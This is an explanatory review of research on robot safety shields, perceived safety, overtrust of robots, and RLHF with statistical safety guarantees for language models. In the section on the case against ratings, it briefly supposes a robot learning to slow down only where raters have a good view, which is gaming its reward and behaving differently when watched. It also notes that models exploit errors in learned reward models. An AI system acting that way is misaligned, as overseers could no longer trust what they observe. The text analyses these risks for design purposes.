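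Working beside a robot can be stressful even if it always stops in time. Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a factory robot that carries a sharp cutting tool and stops if anyone gets too close. They count preventing stress as part of safety because stress can damage people's health.

### Stopping early or slowing down

In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023) tested how people react to two safety layers that both guarantee a robot arm will always come to rest before a person can reach it, provided nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. The arm followed a fixed programme, but somebody working beside an arm with a learned policy would see the same kinds of stops.

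The simpler layer stopped the arm whenever someone reached into an invisible box around it. The box covered the space the arm needed for its task plus a margin of 37 centimetres, which is how far a person can move in the 0.186 seconds the system needs to detect them and stop the arm.

The adaptive layer uses the arm's actual position and speed. Like Thumm and Althoff's shield, it allows each short movement only after verifying an emergency stop that could follow it. The arm stays on its planned path, slows down when a person gets close and speeds up again when there is room. This lets it keep working on one side while someone reaches in on the other.

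Each of the 28 participants worked with only one of the layers. They fetched jigsaw pieces one at a time from the base of the arm and completed the puzzle 12 times over three days.

| | Cage | Adaptive layer |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's idle time per puzzle (median) | 56.6 s | 36.2 s |
| Person's time per puzzle (median) | 128.5 s | 137.4 s |
| People who said they needed more time to adapt | 1 of 13 | 6 of 15 |

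The adaptive layer cut the arm's idle time by 36% (p < 0.00001) but did not significantly change people's own working time. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the groups after one trial (p = 0.28). It then rose in both groups, but after 12 trials it was higher with the cage (p = 0.01). This is only moderate evidence of a difference, because it comes from one of nine such tests on the questionnaires, and a strict correction for nine tests would require p < 0.006.

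Both layers used the same emergency stop, so the difference cannot come from how abruptly the arm braked. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people felt safer with the cage because it stopped the arm earlier and further away. The cage's rule may also be easier to work out. One person with the adaptive layer believed the arm sped up after a delay to make up for lost time, which it never did. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they rated their understanding of the arm (p = 0.18).

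Only one person in each group found it annoying when the arm waited for them, and only three of the 28 disagreed that the waiting made them feel safer. The instructions were to work quickly but without rushing, so workers with a production target might be less patient. Still, the more restrictive of two verified systems had the higher ratings in this study, so a less conservative shield does not necessarily feel better.

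A single short session would not have revealed this difference, and asking people at the wrong time can also leave discomfort undetected. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a virtual-reality experiment on prompted and unprompted feedback, in which robots stopped for safety whenever they came within a metre of a person or another robot. Both groups judged whether the robot carrying their crates had kept "sufficient distance", and the prompted group did so after every third crate.

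The prompted group gave more answers than the unprompted group (9.2 per person against 5.2), and a higher average share of them were positive (93% against 78%). But the unprompted answers better reflected people's later ratings of perceived safety (estimated difference 1.0, 95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). The researchers suggest two reasons for the positive answers: the prompt appeared just as the robot completed a task, and the safety stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always "sufficient" in a technical sense. A designer who adjusts a shield using such answers could wrongly conclude that people are content. Few researchers would probably notice, since only one of the 20 studies of robots trained with human feedback in the accompanying review measured perceived safety.

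### Correcting a driver's own commands

A safety layer can also change what a person is doing. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, studied 83 people driving in a realistic racing simulator, and compared two safety filters with no assistance. Both filters rely on a safety value, $V$, which satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, which is negative if the car is off the track or touching another car. $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows command $u$. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if every command is the safest one available.

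A "last-resort" filter leaves the driver in full control while $V$ is positive and overrides the driver with the safest command when $V$ reaches zero. Oh and colleagues propose a filter that uses the barrier condition from the section on personal barriers, which lets $V$ fall by at most a fixed fraction in each step. Their filter applies the command closest to the driver's among those that meet this condition.

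Suppose the smooth filter lets the value fall by at most a tenth of its current level per step, and the value is now 2. If the driver brakes too late and the value would fall to 1.7, the filter changes the braking or steering just enough to keep it at 1.8. The last-resort filter would do nothing yet, but might have to brake as hard as possible a moment later.

Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the smooth filter than with the last-resort one, and the smooth filter kept them at least as safe. Compared with no assistance, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. A neural network estimates the safety value, so neither filter has a safety proof like those for the grid-world shields. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, which probably makes people more willing to let a car approach its limits.

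The smooth filter acts earlier than the last-resort one and stays closer to the driver's command, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. But in Pereira and colleagues' study, the cage also differed from the adaptive layer by acting early, so people may dislike protection that intervenes only at the last moment. That would be a problem for shield designers, because a minimally interfering shield always acts at the last moment.

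### Going round a person

A robot can avoid many last-moment stops by planning its path around people. This is called human-aware motion planning, and it uses information such as a person's distance from the robot or the direction of their gaze. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), people did a shared task with a robot that planned this way and with one that always took the shortest path.

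| Measure | Change with human-aware planning |
|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% shorter |
| Time when both were moving | 19.9% more |
| Person's idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot's idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

People also felt safer and more comfortable with the human-aware robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. The team finished sooner even though the robot kept further away, which suggests that a robot can keep a greater distance without slowing the team down if it plans for it. The distance alone may explain why people felt safer, since the experiment did not compare the two planners at equal distances.

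Physical protection could also explain the results if it differed between the conditions. *Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration*, Lasota's 2014 thesis covering the same comparison, also presents a real-time safety system that tracks the distance between person and robot. It is not clear that this system was active in both conditions. The results are therefore evidence about path planning, but they do not show how much planning adds to a shield already in place.

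Newer studies of adaptive robots have had mixed results. In the user study in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), people reported feeling safer and more comfortable with a robot that adjusted its speed and movements to them than with one that did not, and trusting it more. Their own ratings and physiological measurements also indicated a lower mental workload.

Borelli, Morandini and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they compared two collision-avoidance methods in *Workspace Sharing with Proximity-Aware Robots*. Twenty-four university researchers worked on a car door beside a robot arm with distance sensors on one of its segments. One controller moved only that segment away from people. The other used a geometric model of the whole arm, so it could also move the wrist, which had no sensors, away from them.

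None of the ratings differed significantly between the two controllers. The averages for trust, usability, workload and fluency all slightly favoured the simpler one. In their comments, however, 14 people preferred the whole-arm controller, often because it seemed to respond to them. One participant felt safer because the robot "adjusted its position to avoid me". Others found its small corrections jerky or hard to predict.

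The two controllers may have been too similar for the ratings to differ. Their closest approaches averaged 33 and 34 centimetres in one task, and 29 and 31 in the other. Like the coffee experiment, this one had no unprotected version for comparison. None of the scales measured perceived safety directly.

The complaints about small corrections fit an earlier finding about how people interpret a robot's movements. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and Forlizzi, 2015) compared three types of motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without collisions but is planned without considering what the person can infer from it. Predictable motion matches what the person expects, and legible motion makes the robot's intention clear. For example, a legible motion toward the left of two cups might start by swinging the arm a little further left than necessary, so that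 the person can quickly tell which cup it is reaching for.

Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. Functional motion sometimes harmed coordination, which made the task less efficient and lowered people's opinion of the collaboration. A shield that considers only collisions produces functional motion whenever it overrides the policy, even if the policy's movements are legible.

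### A shield that follows the user's preference

Instead of making a detour easier to read, a designer could let people choose it. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, built a shield that takes account of both safety and the user's wishes. The learning agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which is the total reward it expects from then on. On each step the shield then works as follows:

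1. It receives the agent's proposed action and lists the actions that do not lead to an unsafe state.
2. If the proposal is unsafe, it replaces it with a safe action picked at random.
3. It looks up the user's preferred action for that state. If this action is safe and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the current choice, it becomes the new choice.
4. If the final action differs from the proposal, the robot can explain the change by describing what would have happened otherwise.

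Suppose the agent proposes going straight on, with an estimated value of 5, but the user wants the robot to pass obstacles clockwise. The robot turns clockwise if that turn is safe and also has a value of 5, but goes straight on if the turn's value is 4.9.

The value condition limits the influence of preferences. Once the agent always proposes its highest-valued action, and that action is safe, a preferred action can replace it only if the two have exactly the same estimated value. Preferences therefore matter most early in learning, when many estimates are equal and the agent often tries actions at random. They can also matter later in an open grid, where several routes may be equally short. But they will rarely make a trained robot take a longer route for somebody's comfort.

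The random replacement in step 2 is also a poor choice for onlookers because they can't predict it. The preferred action often corrects this in step 3, but only if its value is high enough.

### What 26 people thought of the preference shield

In the experiment, 26 people placed obstacles and a goal on a grid and chose how the robot should move: clockwise or anticlockwise round obstacles, or towards the north or south of the map. Each person then saw four versions of the robot in random order, which differed in whether the robot used the person's preference and whether it gave explanations. People stated a preference every time, even when the robot was going to ignore it.

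Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how well they understood why the robot moved as it did (legibility), whether they knew what it would do next (predictability), and whether it behaved as expected (expectability). Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these three ratings into a transparency score. Participants also rated how safe and comfortable they would feel interacting with the robot again, and how reliable they would consider it.

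The table gives the significant differences from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare each person's ratings of two versions. Each cell contains the test statistic $z$ with the p-value in brackets, and a dash means the researchers list no significant difference. "Both" is the version with preferences and explanations, and "neither" is ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Rating | Both vs neither | Both vs explanations only | Both vs preferences only | Preferences only vs neither | Preferences only vs explanations only |
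|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | −2.91 (0.004) | −3.20 (0.001) | – | – | −2.38 (0.017) |
| Predictability | −2.61 (0.009) | −3.02 (0.002) | – | – | – |
| Expectability | −3.02 (0.003) | −3.05 (0.002) | −2.08 (0.037) | – | – |
| Transparency | −3.14 (0.002) | −3.40 (<0.001) | −2.09 (0.036) | – | −2.18 (0.030) |
| Safety | −3.02 (<0.001) | −3.07 (0.002) | −2.69 (0.007) | – | – |
| Comfort | −3.37 (<0.001) | −2.81 (0.005) | −2.07 (0.039) | −2.10 (0.036) | – |
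| Reliability | −2.32 (0.020) | – | – | – | – |

(The p-value for safety in the first column is probably a misprint, because a $z$ of −3.02 corresponds to about 0.003.)

People rated the version with both preferences and explanations as safer and more comfortable than each of the other three. Because each rating involves six pairwise comparisons, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. All three differences in safety ratings meet this threshold.

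The evidence for the preference shield without explanations is much weaker. It did not differ significantly from ordinary learning in transparency, safety or reliability. The difference in comfort, presumably in the shield's favour, had a p-value of 0.036, which would not be significant after the correction.

Explanations alone did not help either. The robot that only explained its actions did not differ significantly from ordinary learning on any of the seven ratings, and people found it less sociable than the other three robots. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people felt disregarded because the robot explained its actions while ignoring what they had asked for. This may not apply to a robot that never asks people for a preference.

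Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that an increase in transparency "leads to" an increase in safety, comfort and reliability, but their tests do not establish this. They tested how the versions of the robot affected transparency and, separately, how they affected safety. They did not test whether the two were related, so the study does not report even a correlation between them. The experiment does support the claim that adding both features made the robot seem safer, because every participant tried every version in random order.

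People might feel safer because the robot does what they asked, whether or not they understand it better. A designer could check whether the people whose transparency ratings rose most also had the largest rise in perceived safety, but this would show only a correlation. To test whether understanding the robot better makes people feel safer, an experiment would have to change how well they understand it while keeping its movements the same. The version with only explanations comes closest to this, but it did not make the robot significantly more transparent.

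The robot moved round a grid that the participants had set up themselves, so the danger was small and the preferences were about direction. The study therefore doesn't show whether the shield would reassure someone whose path a robot is about to cross. Preferences for "north" and "clockwise" sped up the robot's learning because they happened to lead towards the goal, while "south" and "anticlockwise" slowed it down.

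### Explaining what the shield forbids

The explanations in this experiment were single sentences. A formal shield may contain thousands of states, and the reason it blocks an action can depend on events several steps ahead. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the explanation into three levels that a person can go through in turn.

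The method sorts states into four categories, using the risk that a probabilistic shield calculates for each action. A state is safe if every action has an acceptable risk, critical if only some do, dangerous if none does, and unsafe if the agent has already broken the rule.

Rieder and colleagues give the example of a vehicle at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. Someone wants to know why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed.

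1. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. A smaller tree for critical states shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is less than 5 metres. If it were greater than 5 metres, keeping the same speed would be safe too.
3. An execution tree shows the consequences of keeping that speed. The vehicle would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

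One tree for the whole shield would be too large to read. In the benchmark tests, the split trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, and the claim that people can understand them is based on this difference in size. Rieder and colleagues list no user study among their contributions, and a small tree could still confuse people or leave them just as nervous. Results from Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest that people may not value an explanation from a robot that ignores their wishes.

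The trees seem most useful to an engineer or safety inspector who has time to ask why the robot stopped. Somebody walking towards the robot in a corridor needs to know in advance what it will do. In *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021) argue that a worker can become anxious when a robot changes course and approaches without signalling its plan. They combine human-aware planning with devices that communicate the planned path to the worker by touch.

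Visual signals can also help. Billmers (2017) had people work with a robot on a simulated manufacturing task and tested a screen showing a live simulation of the workspace, lights on the robot's arm, and a display built into the floor. With feedback, the robot spent at least 12% less time blocked on average. The arm lights helped people avoid blocking the robot, and when they did block it, the floor display helped them clear the way about 20% faster than the other signals did.

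## Where verified and perceived safety disagree, and how they can be combined

Whether a robot is verified is separate from whether people feel safe near it, and all four combinations are possible. For example, lights on a robot's arm or a display in the floor could reassure people just as well if the robot had no safety proof.

| | People feel safe | People feel unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The arm in Pereira and colleagues' study that stopped whenever somebody reached into the box around it | The racing drone that stopped just short of its limit, if somebody had been standing right behind that limit |
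| Not verified | An emergency guide robot that people followed in a mock fire, minutes after it had led them into the wrong room | Song and colleagues' remote-controlled delivery robot at its top speed |

An unverified robot that people like is more dangerous than a verified robot that frightens them. People complain about the frightening robot, so its owner soon learns about the problem, but nobody complains about the other one until it hurts somebody. In the meantime, people may stand closer to it and watch it less.

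### Why proof and feeling come apart

People judge a robot by the trips they see, and serious failures are usually too rare for them to see. Suppose a robot's vision system misses a person once in 10,000 trips. An employee who meets the robot four times every working day sees about 1,000 trips a year and has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure, so they could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the robot is safe. A company with 20 of these robots, each making 50 trips a day, has one such failure every ten days on average.

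A designer can at least include such failures in the model, whereas an onlooker has no way to estimate how likely they are. Könighofer and colleagues write that sensors fail infrequently but that the results can be catastrophic. They suggest giving each failure a probability, because leaving failures out is too optimistic and assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to give a useful shield.

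Even constant failures can be hard to recognise. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) studied how people react when a robot guides them badly through a virtual maze. In pilot tests, the researchers had to discard several kinds of bad guidance because participants didn't notice it was bad. One robot kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants didn't understand that it was stuck. Another searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

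Most models leave out discomfort because larger models make shields harder to compute, so designers remove every feature that has no bearing on safety. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the destination as examples. The designer of a corridor robot would probably also remove the noise of its motor and whether people have seen it coming. A proof about the reduced model then can't establish whether the robot will startle people from behind.

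A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. A guide robot could be proven never to bump into anyone and still lead a crowd to a locked door. People who hear that it is "verified safe" may not realise that the proof covers only collisions.

Fear of a verified robot can also be a sign that the model used to verify it is wrong. For example, staff may know that people run out of a particular lift every evening, faster than the designer assumed anyone could move. It makes sense to ask staff why they are afraid before treating their fear as mere discomfort.

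### The case for aiming at perceived safety

Marta and colleagues prefer perceived safety to worst-case proofs mainly because such proofs make robots less useful. Making a robot less useful can also make people less safe, if the alternative is more dangerous. In the invented example from the first section, the robot injured two people a year and the trolleys it replaced had injured five. If requiring a stricter proof makes the robot so slow that the office goes back to its trolleys, three more people will be injured each year.

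Perceived safety may also affect whether people accept a robot. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of research on robots for older adults, notes that people are unlikely to use a robot they consider untrustworthy. If they do not use it, they do not benefit from its verified safety.

People also care about things that no engineer has written down. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, ask whether an automated car should cut into a line of traffic to increase its reward. A rule about collisions cannot settle the question, because the car might cut in without touching anyone, but most drivers would have an opinion. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that relatively little research addresses how to keep a robot's behaviour comfortable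 and socially acceptable while it is still learning.

Acceptance and unwritten goals are good reasons to measure perceived safety. Usefulness is a weaker reason, because a designer can make a robot less cautious without changing the goal. Milder assumptions about people or a small permitted risk also let the robot move faster, and the designer can still state what the guarantee is and when it holds.

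### The case against

Ratings are a poor defence against rare harms. Suppose a designer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one rollout in 10,000 ends in an injury. Raters would have to watch about 30,000 rollouts without seeing an injury, since $0.9999^{30{,}000}$ is about 5%. At a minute each, that would take 500 hours. Showing raters only unfamiliar rollouts, as in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, helps with rare events that happen during training, but not with events that have never happened. A proof would still cover those events if the model includes them as possibilities.

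Raters can also be mistaken or dishonest. Gu and colleagues criticize research on safe robot learning for often neglecting the possibility that people give wrong safety signals. They add that people hold different values, which the robot has to balance, and that some might mislead it on purpose. An employee who wants the robot gone could rate every trip "very unsafe", and one who is always waiting for parcels could rate every trip "very safe". Averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement, as in the two-loop examples.

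People's views can also change when the robot's behavior doesn't. *Do Mistakes Matter? (2024)* describes a study in which a robot made errors while bathing people in bed or feeding them. In the bathing task, younger adults' trust fell when the errors began, then returned to its earlier level while the errors continued. A shield whose strictness depended on their trust would have tightened and then relaxed, although the robot had not improved. Gu and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's feedback depended on the robot's current policy, so someone used to a reckless robot may rate a mediocre one as very safe.

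The last problem is that training for good ratings rewards anything that raises them, whether or not it makes the robot safer. A designer could make the robot crouch, as Spot did, without changing its stopping distance. The two-loop method limits this because the ratings can change only one number, but a reward function learned from ratings allows much more of it. A robot trained on one might learn to slow down only where raters have a good view, if that is enough to earn good ratings on the recordings.

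Ratings are suitable for behaviour that people can observe and that does no lasting harm if the designer gets it wrong, such as how abruptly a robot turns, but not for collisions.

### When people trust a robot too much

Linard's lecture distinguishes distrust, overtrust and calibrated trust, where people rely on a system as much as its abilities justify. The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from a mock fire.

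In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios (2016)*, Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a conference room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For half the participants, it performed poorly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and circling there. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had used to enter the building was marked with exit signs.

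All 26 people followed the robot. Thirteen of them had seen it perform poorly, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Thirteen is a small group, but if only 79% of people would follow a robot they had seen perform poorly, the chance of all 13 doing so would be just 5%.

The researchers then tested less reliable robots with 16 more people. An experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down, and it pointed six of them towards a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of these 16 people followed the robot.

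It is less clear why participants followed the robot. The back exit in the main experiment was real, so following the robot there was not obviously a mistake. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people faced it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that participants might have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner's slides report that realism scores were low and that few people noticed the exit sign. But participants said they trusted the robot, and people in real evacuations tend to leave by the door they came in by, so the robot probably did change where participants went.

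In virtual experiments, people are much less forgiving. In the maze study by Robinette and colleagues, people chose whether to use a robot guide for one maze, then chose again for a second. When the robot had performed badly, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53%. Reported trust matched the decision to use the robot fairly well, with a correlation of 0.745.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports another virtual experiment, in which some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robots.

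| What the participant had seen | One robot leads the way to the exit | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

These people clearly took the evidence into account. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that the physical experiment differed because people felt in danger, and that they may have shifted responsibility onto the robot. The low realism scores are evidence against the idea that they felt in danger. Wagner writes that attempts to confirm the virtual results with physical robots have had mixed success.

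A later physical experiment supports part of the 2016 result. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off smoke alarms while people were reading in an office, and a robot led them towards a more distant exit that they did not know. Twelve of the 14 people followed it. The robot had not failed beforehand, so the experiment shows that people follow robots in an alarm, but not that they ignore evidence that a robot is unreliable.

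People can also overtrust robots outside emergencies. In *Who Should I Believe? (2025)*, a healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether its transparency was low or high. Better explanations may therefore not be enough to prevent overtrust.

For a shield that depends on ratings, overtrust means that people approve settings they would reject if they knew the risk. Wagner's design principles for evacuation robots suggest verifying safety before encouraging trust. He wants the robots to appear authoritative so that people obey them, but he would allow them into buildings only if their developers have shown that they do no harm, since a convincing robot that gives wrong directions is worse than no robot.

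### A verified floor with personal limits above it

A designer can use both kinds of limit by giving the verified one priority. The verified limit is a floor, and a person's preference may only tighten it. For a minimum distance, this means

$$\theta=\max(\theta_{\text{verified}},\ \theta_{\text{person}}).$$

If the verified minimum distance is 0.8 metres, the robot stays 0.8 metres from someone who would accept 0.5 and 1.4 metres from someone who wants 1.4. Overtrust can then make the robot leave less space than it should, but never less than 0.8 metres.

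The same principle works for limits other than distance. Let $A_{\text{verified}}(s)$ be the actions that the formal shield permits in state $s$, and $A_{\text{person}}(s)$ those that the person finds acceptable. The robot chooses from

$$A(s)=A_{\text{verified}}(s)\cap A_{\text{person}}(s),$$

the actions on both lists. Angelopoulos and colleagues' shield follows a similar order, because it adopts a preferred action only after checking that it is safe. Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, work on limits that users express in ordinary language. In a layered design, such a comment could add a forbidden zone but never remove a verified one.

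The corridor robot can sometimes accommodate the person who wanted a gap of 0.5 metres by slowing down. If people sidestep at 1 metre per second and the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the formula from the first section requires a gap of 0.8 metres at 2.4 metres per second, but only 0.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second. The proof still holds at the smaller gap if the designer verifies the distance for each speed.

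### When comfort leaves no allowed action

The two lists may have no action in common. Suppose the person who wants 1.4 metres comes round a corner and is now 1 metre from the robot. Whatever the robot does in the next tenth of a second, it will be too close for their comfort. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield realizable if it can always produce a safe action. The verified layer needs this property, but two realizable layers can be unrealizable when combined.

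The comfort limit then has to give way, in a manner the designer has fixed in advance. A simple rule is to choose the verified action that misses the preferred distance by the least:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a\in A_{\text{verified}}(s)}\ \max\big(0,\ \theta_{\text{person}}-d(s,a)\big),$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the distance to the person after action $a$. At the corner, the robot would back away if the formal shield permits it. If there is somebody behind the robot, the shield blocks that move and the robot stays where it is.

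More often, the robot has a permitted action but can't make progress. In the 2.1-metre-wide corridor, a robot and a person who are each half a metre wide can pass with at most 1.1 metres between them, if both keep to the walls. This is enough for the verified minimum of 0.8 metres but not for a preferred distance of 1.4 metres. The robot can wait, but if the person has stopped to talk to a colleague, it could wait for an hour. It could instead ask permission to pass, or pass slowly at 1.1 metres after a set time. Both options are compatible with the proof, so the people in the building can decide which they prefer.

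### When more distance is more dangerous

The rule that preferences may only tighten the limit assumes that a stricter limit is always safer, which is often false for distance. A pavement robot that gives a pedestrian 1.4 metres may have to drive into the road. A robot that waits for a clear path may stop in front of a fire exit, and one of Wagner's principles is that an evacuation robot must not delay people by blocking passageways or exits.

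Giving one person more room for comfort can bring a robot too close to another. Suppose two people stand 2.5 metres apart and a robot half a metre wide wants to pass between them, which leaves 2 metres for the two gaps. The robot fits if each person needs 0.8 metres. If one of them wants 1.4 metres, the other is left with 0.6, which is less than the verified minimum. The designer should therefore run the verified check last, just before the command reaches the motors. If the comfort layer ran afterwards, it could move the robot away from one person and too close to the other.

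The verified check covers only what the model includes, so the model must include both people and, for the pavement robot, the road. Before offering people a range of distances, the designer should verify the whole range, including what the robot does when it has to wait. Some preferred distances will be unavailable in some places.

A layered design also does not fix a floor that is too strict. If worst-case assumptions already force the robot to move very slowly, people's preferences cannot speed it up, so Marta and colleagues' complaint still applies. The designer can reduce the problem by using the floor only to prevent serious physical harm and leaving everything else to people's ratings.

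### Guarantees about people's judgements

The floor guarantees something about physical events. Researchers working on language models have also tried to guarantee something about human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a neural network learns a reward from their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high reward. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. It learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements and a cost from the harmfulness judgements, and tries to keep the cost below a limit.

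Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. They fit the cost $C$ so that the probability of people judging response $y$ to prompt $x$ more harmful than response $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y)-C(x,y'))}}.$$

If the two costs are equal, the probability is one half, and if $y$ costs 2 more, it is 88%. The method then divides the prompts into two parts and takes two steps:

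1. With one part, it trains the language model to maximise the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold $\tau$. The estimate is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is deliberately large, because training tries out many versions of the model on the same data and some look safe by luck.
2. With the other part, which it has held back, it tests the finished model. It computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

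$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ responses, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is at most $\tau$, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose $\tau$ is 0, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the test responses have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 4. With 400 responses, the bound is −0.5 + 0.26 = −0.24, and the model passes. With 100 responses, the bound is −0.5 + 0.52 = 0.02, and the same model fails because there is too little evidence. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$ if the sample average follows a normal distribution and the prompts people send later resemble those in the test.

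### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small language models. With $\delta=0.1$, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest and never got a model that exceeded the threshold on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 runs without a failure would be about 4%, so the result fits the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test in the second step, so this experiment doesn't show how well the test catches a candidate that exceeds the threshold.

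They also compared the method with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, with one run each.

| Threshold $\tau$ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High-confidence method met it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The greater caution did not seem to make the responses less helpful. GPT-4, another language model, compared responses to 100 new prompts and rated the high-confidence model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the high-confidence model more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two models were equally harmless.

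### Why the bound is not about harm itself

The theorem is about the average of $C$, a network's estimate of what people would say. If people find a confident but wrong answer about a medicine harmless, the network learns to give it a low cost. The network's estimates can also be wrong for responses unlike those it learned from. Training the language model makes these errors more likely to matter, because it pushes the model towards responses the network scores well. Chittepu and colleagues note that maximising a learned reward directly has made responses worse, which is why they also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. The held-out test uses new prompts but the same cost network, so it can't detect the network's mistakes.

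The threshold is also hard to interpret. The formula for people's choices contains only the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the same choices equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, and people's choices alone don't determine where zero lies, so an average cost below zero doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm.

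An average can also hide rare disasters, just as a few ordinary rollouts can. If 99 responses have a cost score of −1 and one has a cost score of 90, the average is −0.09, and with enough test data the model would pass.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but the developer may then go back to the original model, which might be no safer. For a robot, the equivalent is to stay in its charging station, which is a much better fallback.

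A designer could make the bound apply to people's actual judgements by having people, rather than a network, rate the held-out examples. This would take fairly little work for a robot with one comfort setting. If 29 randomly chosen people who took no part in the tuning meet the robot and all rate it "fine" or better, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the people in the building would do the same. If one of them disagrees, the designer needs 46 people for the same confidence.
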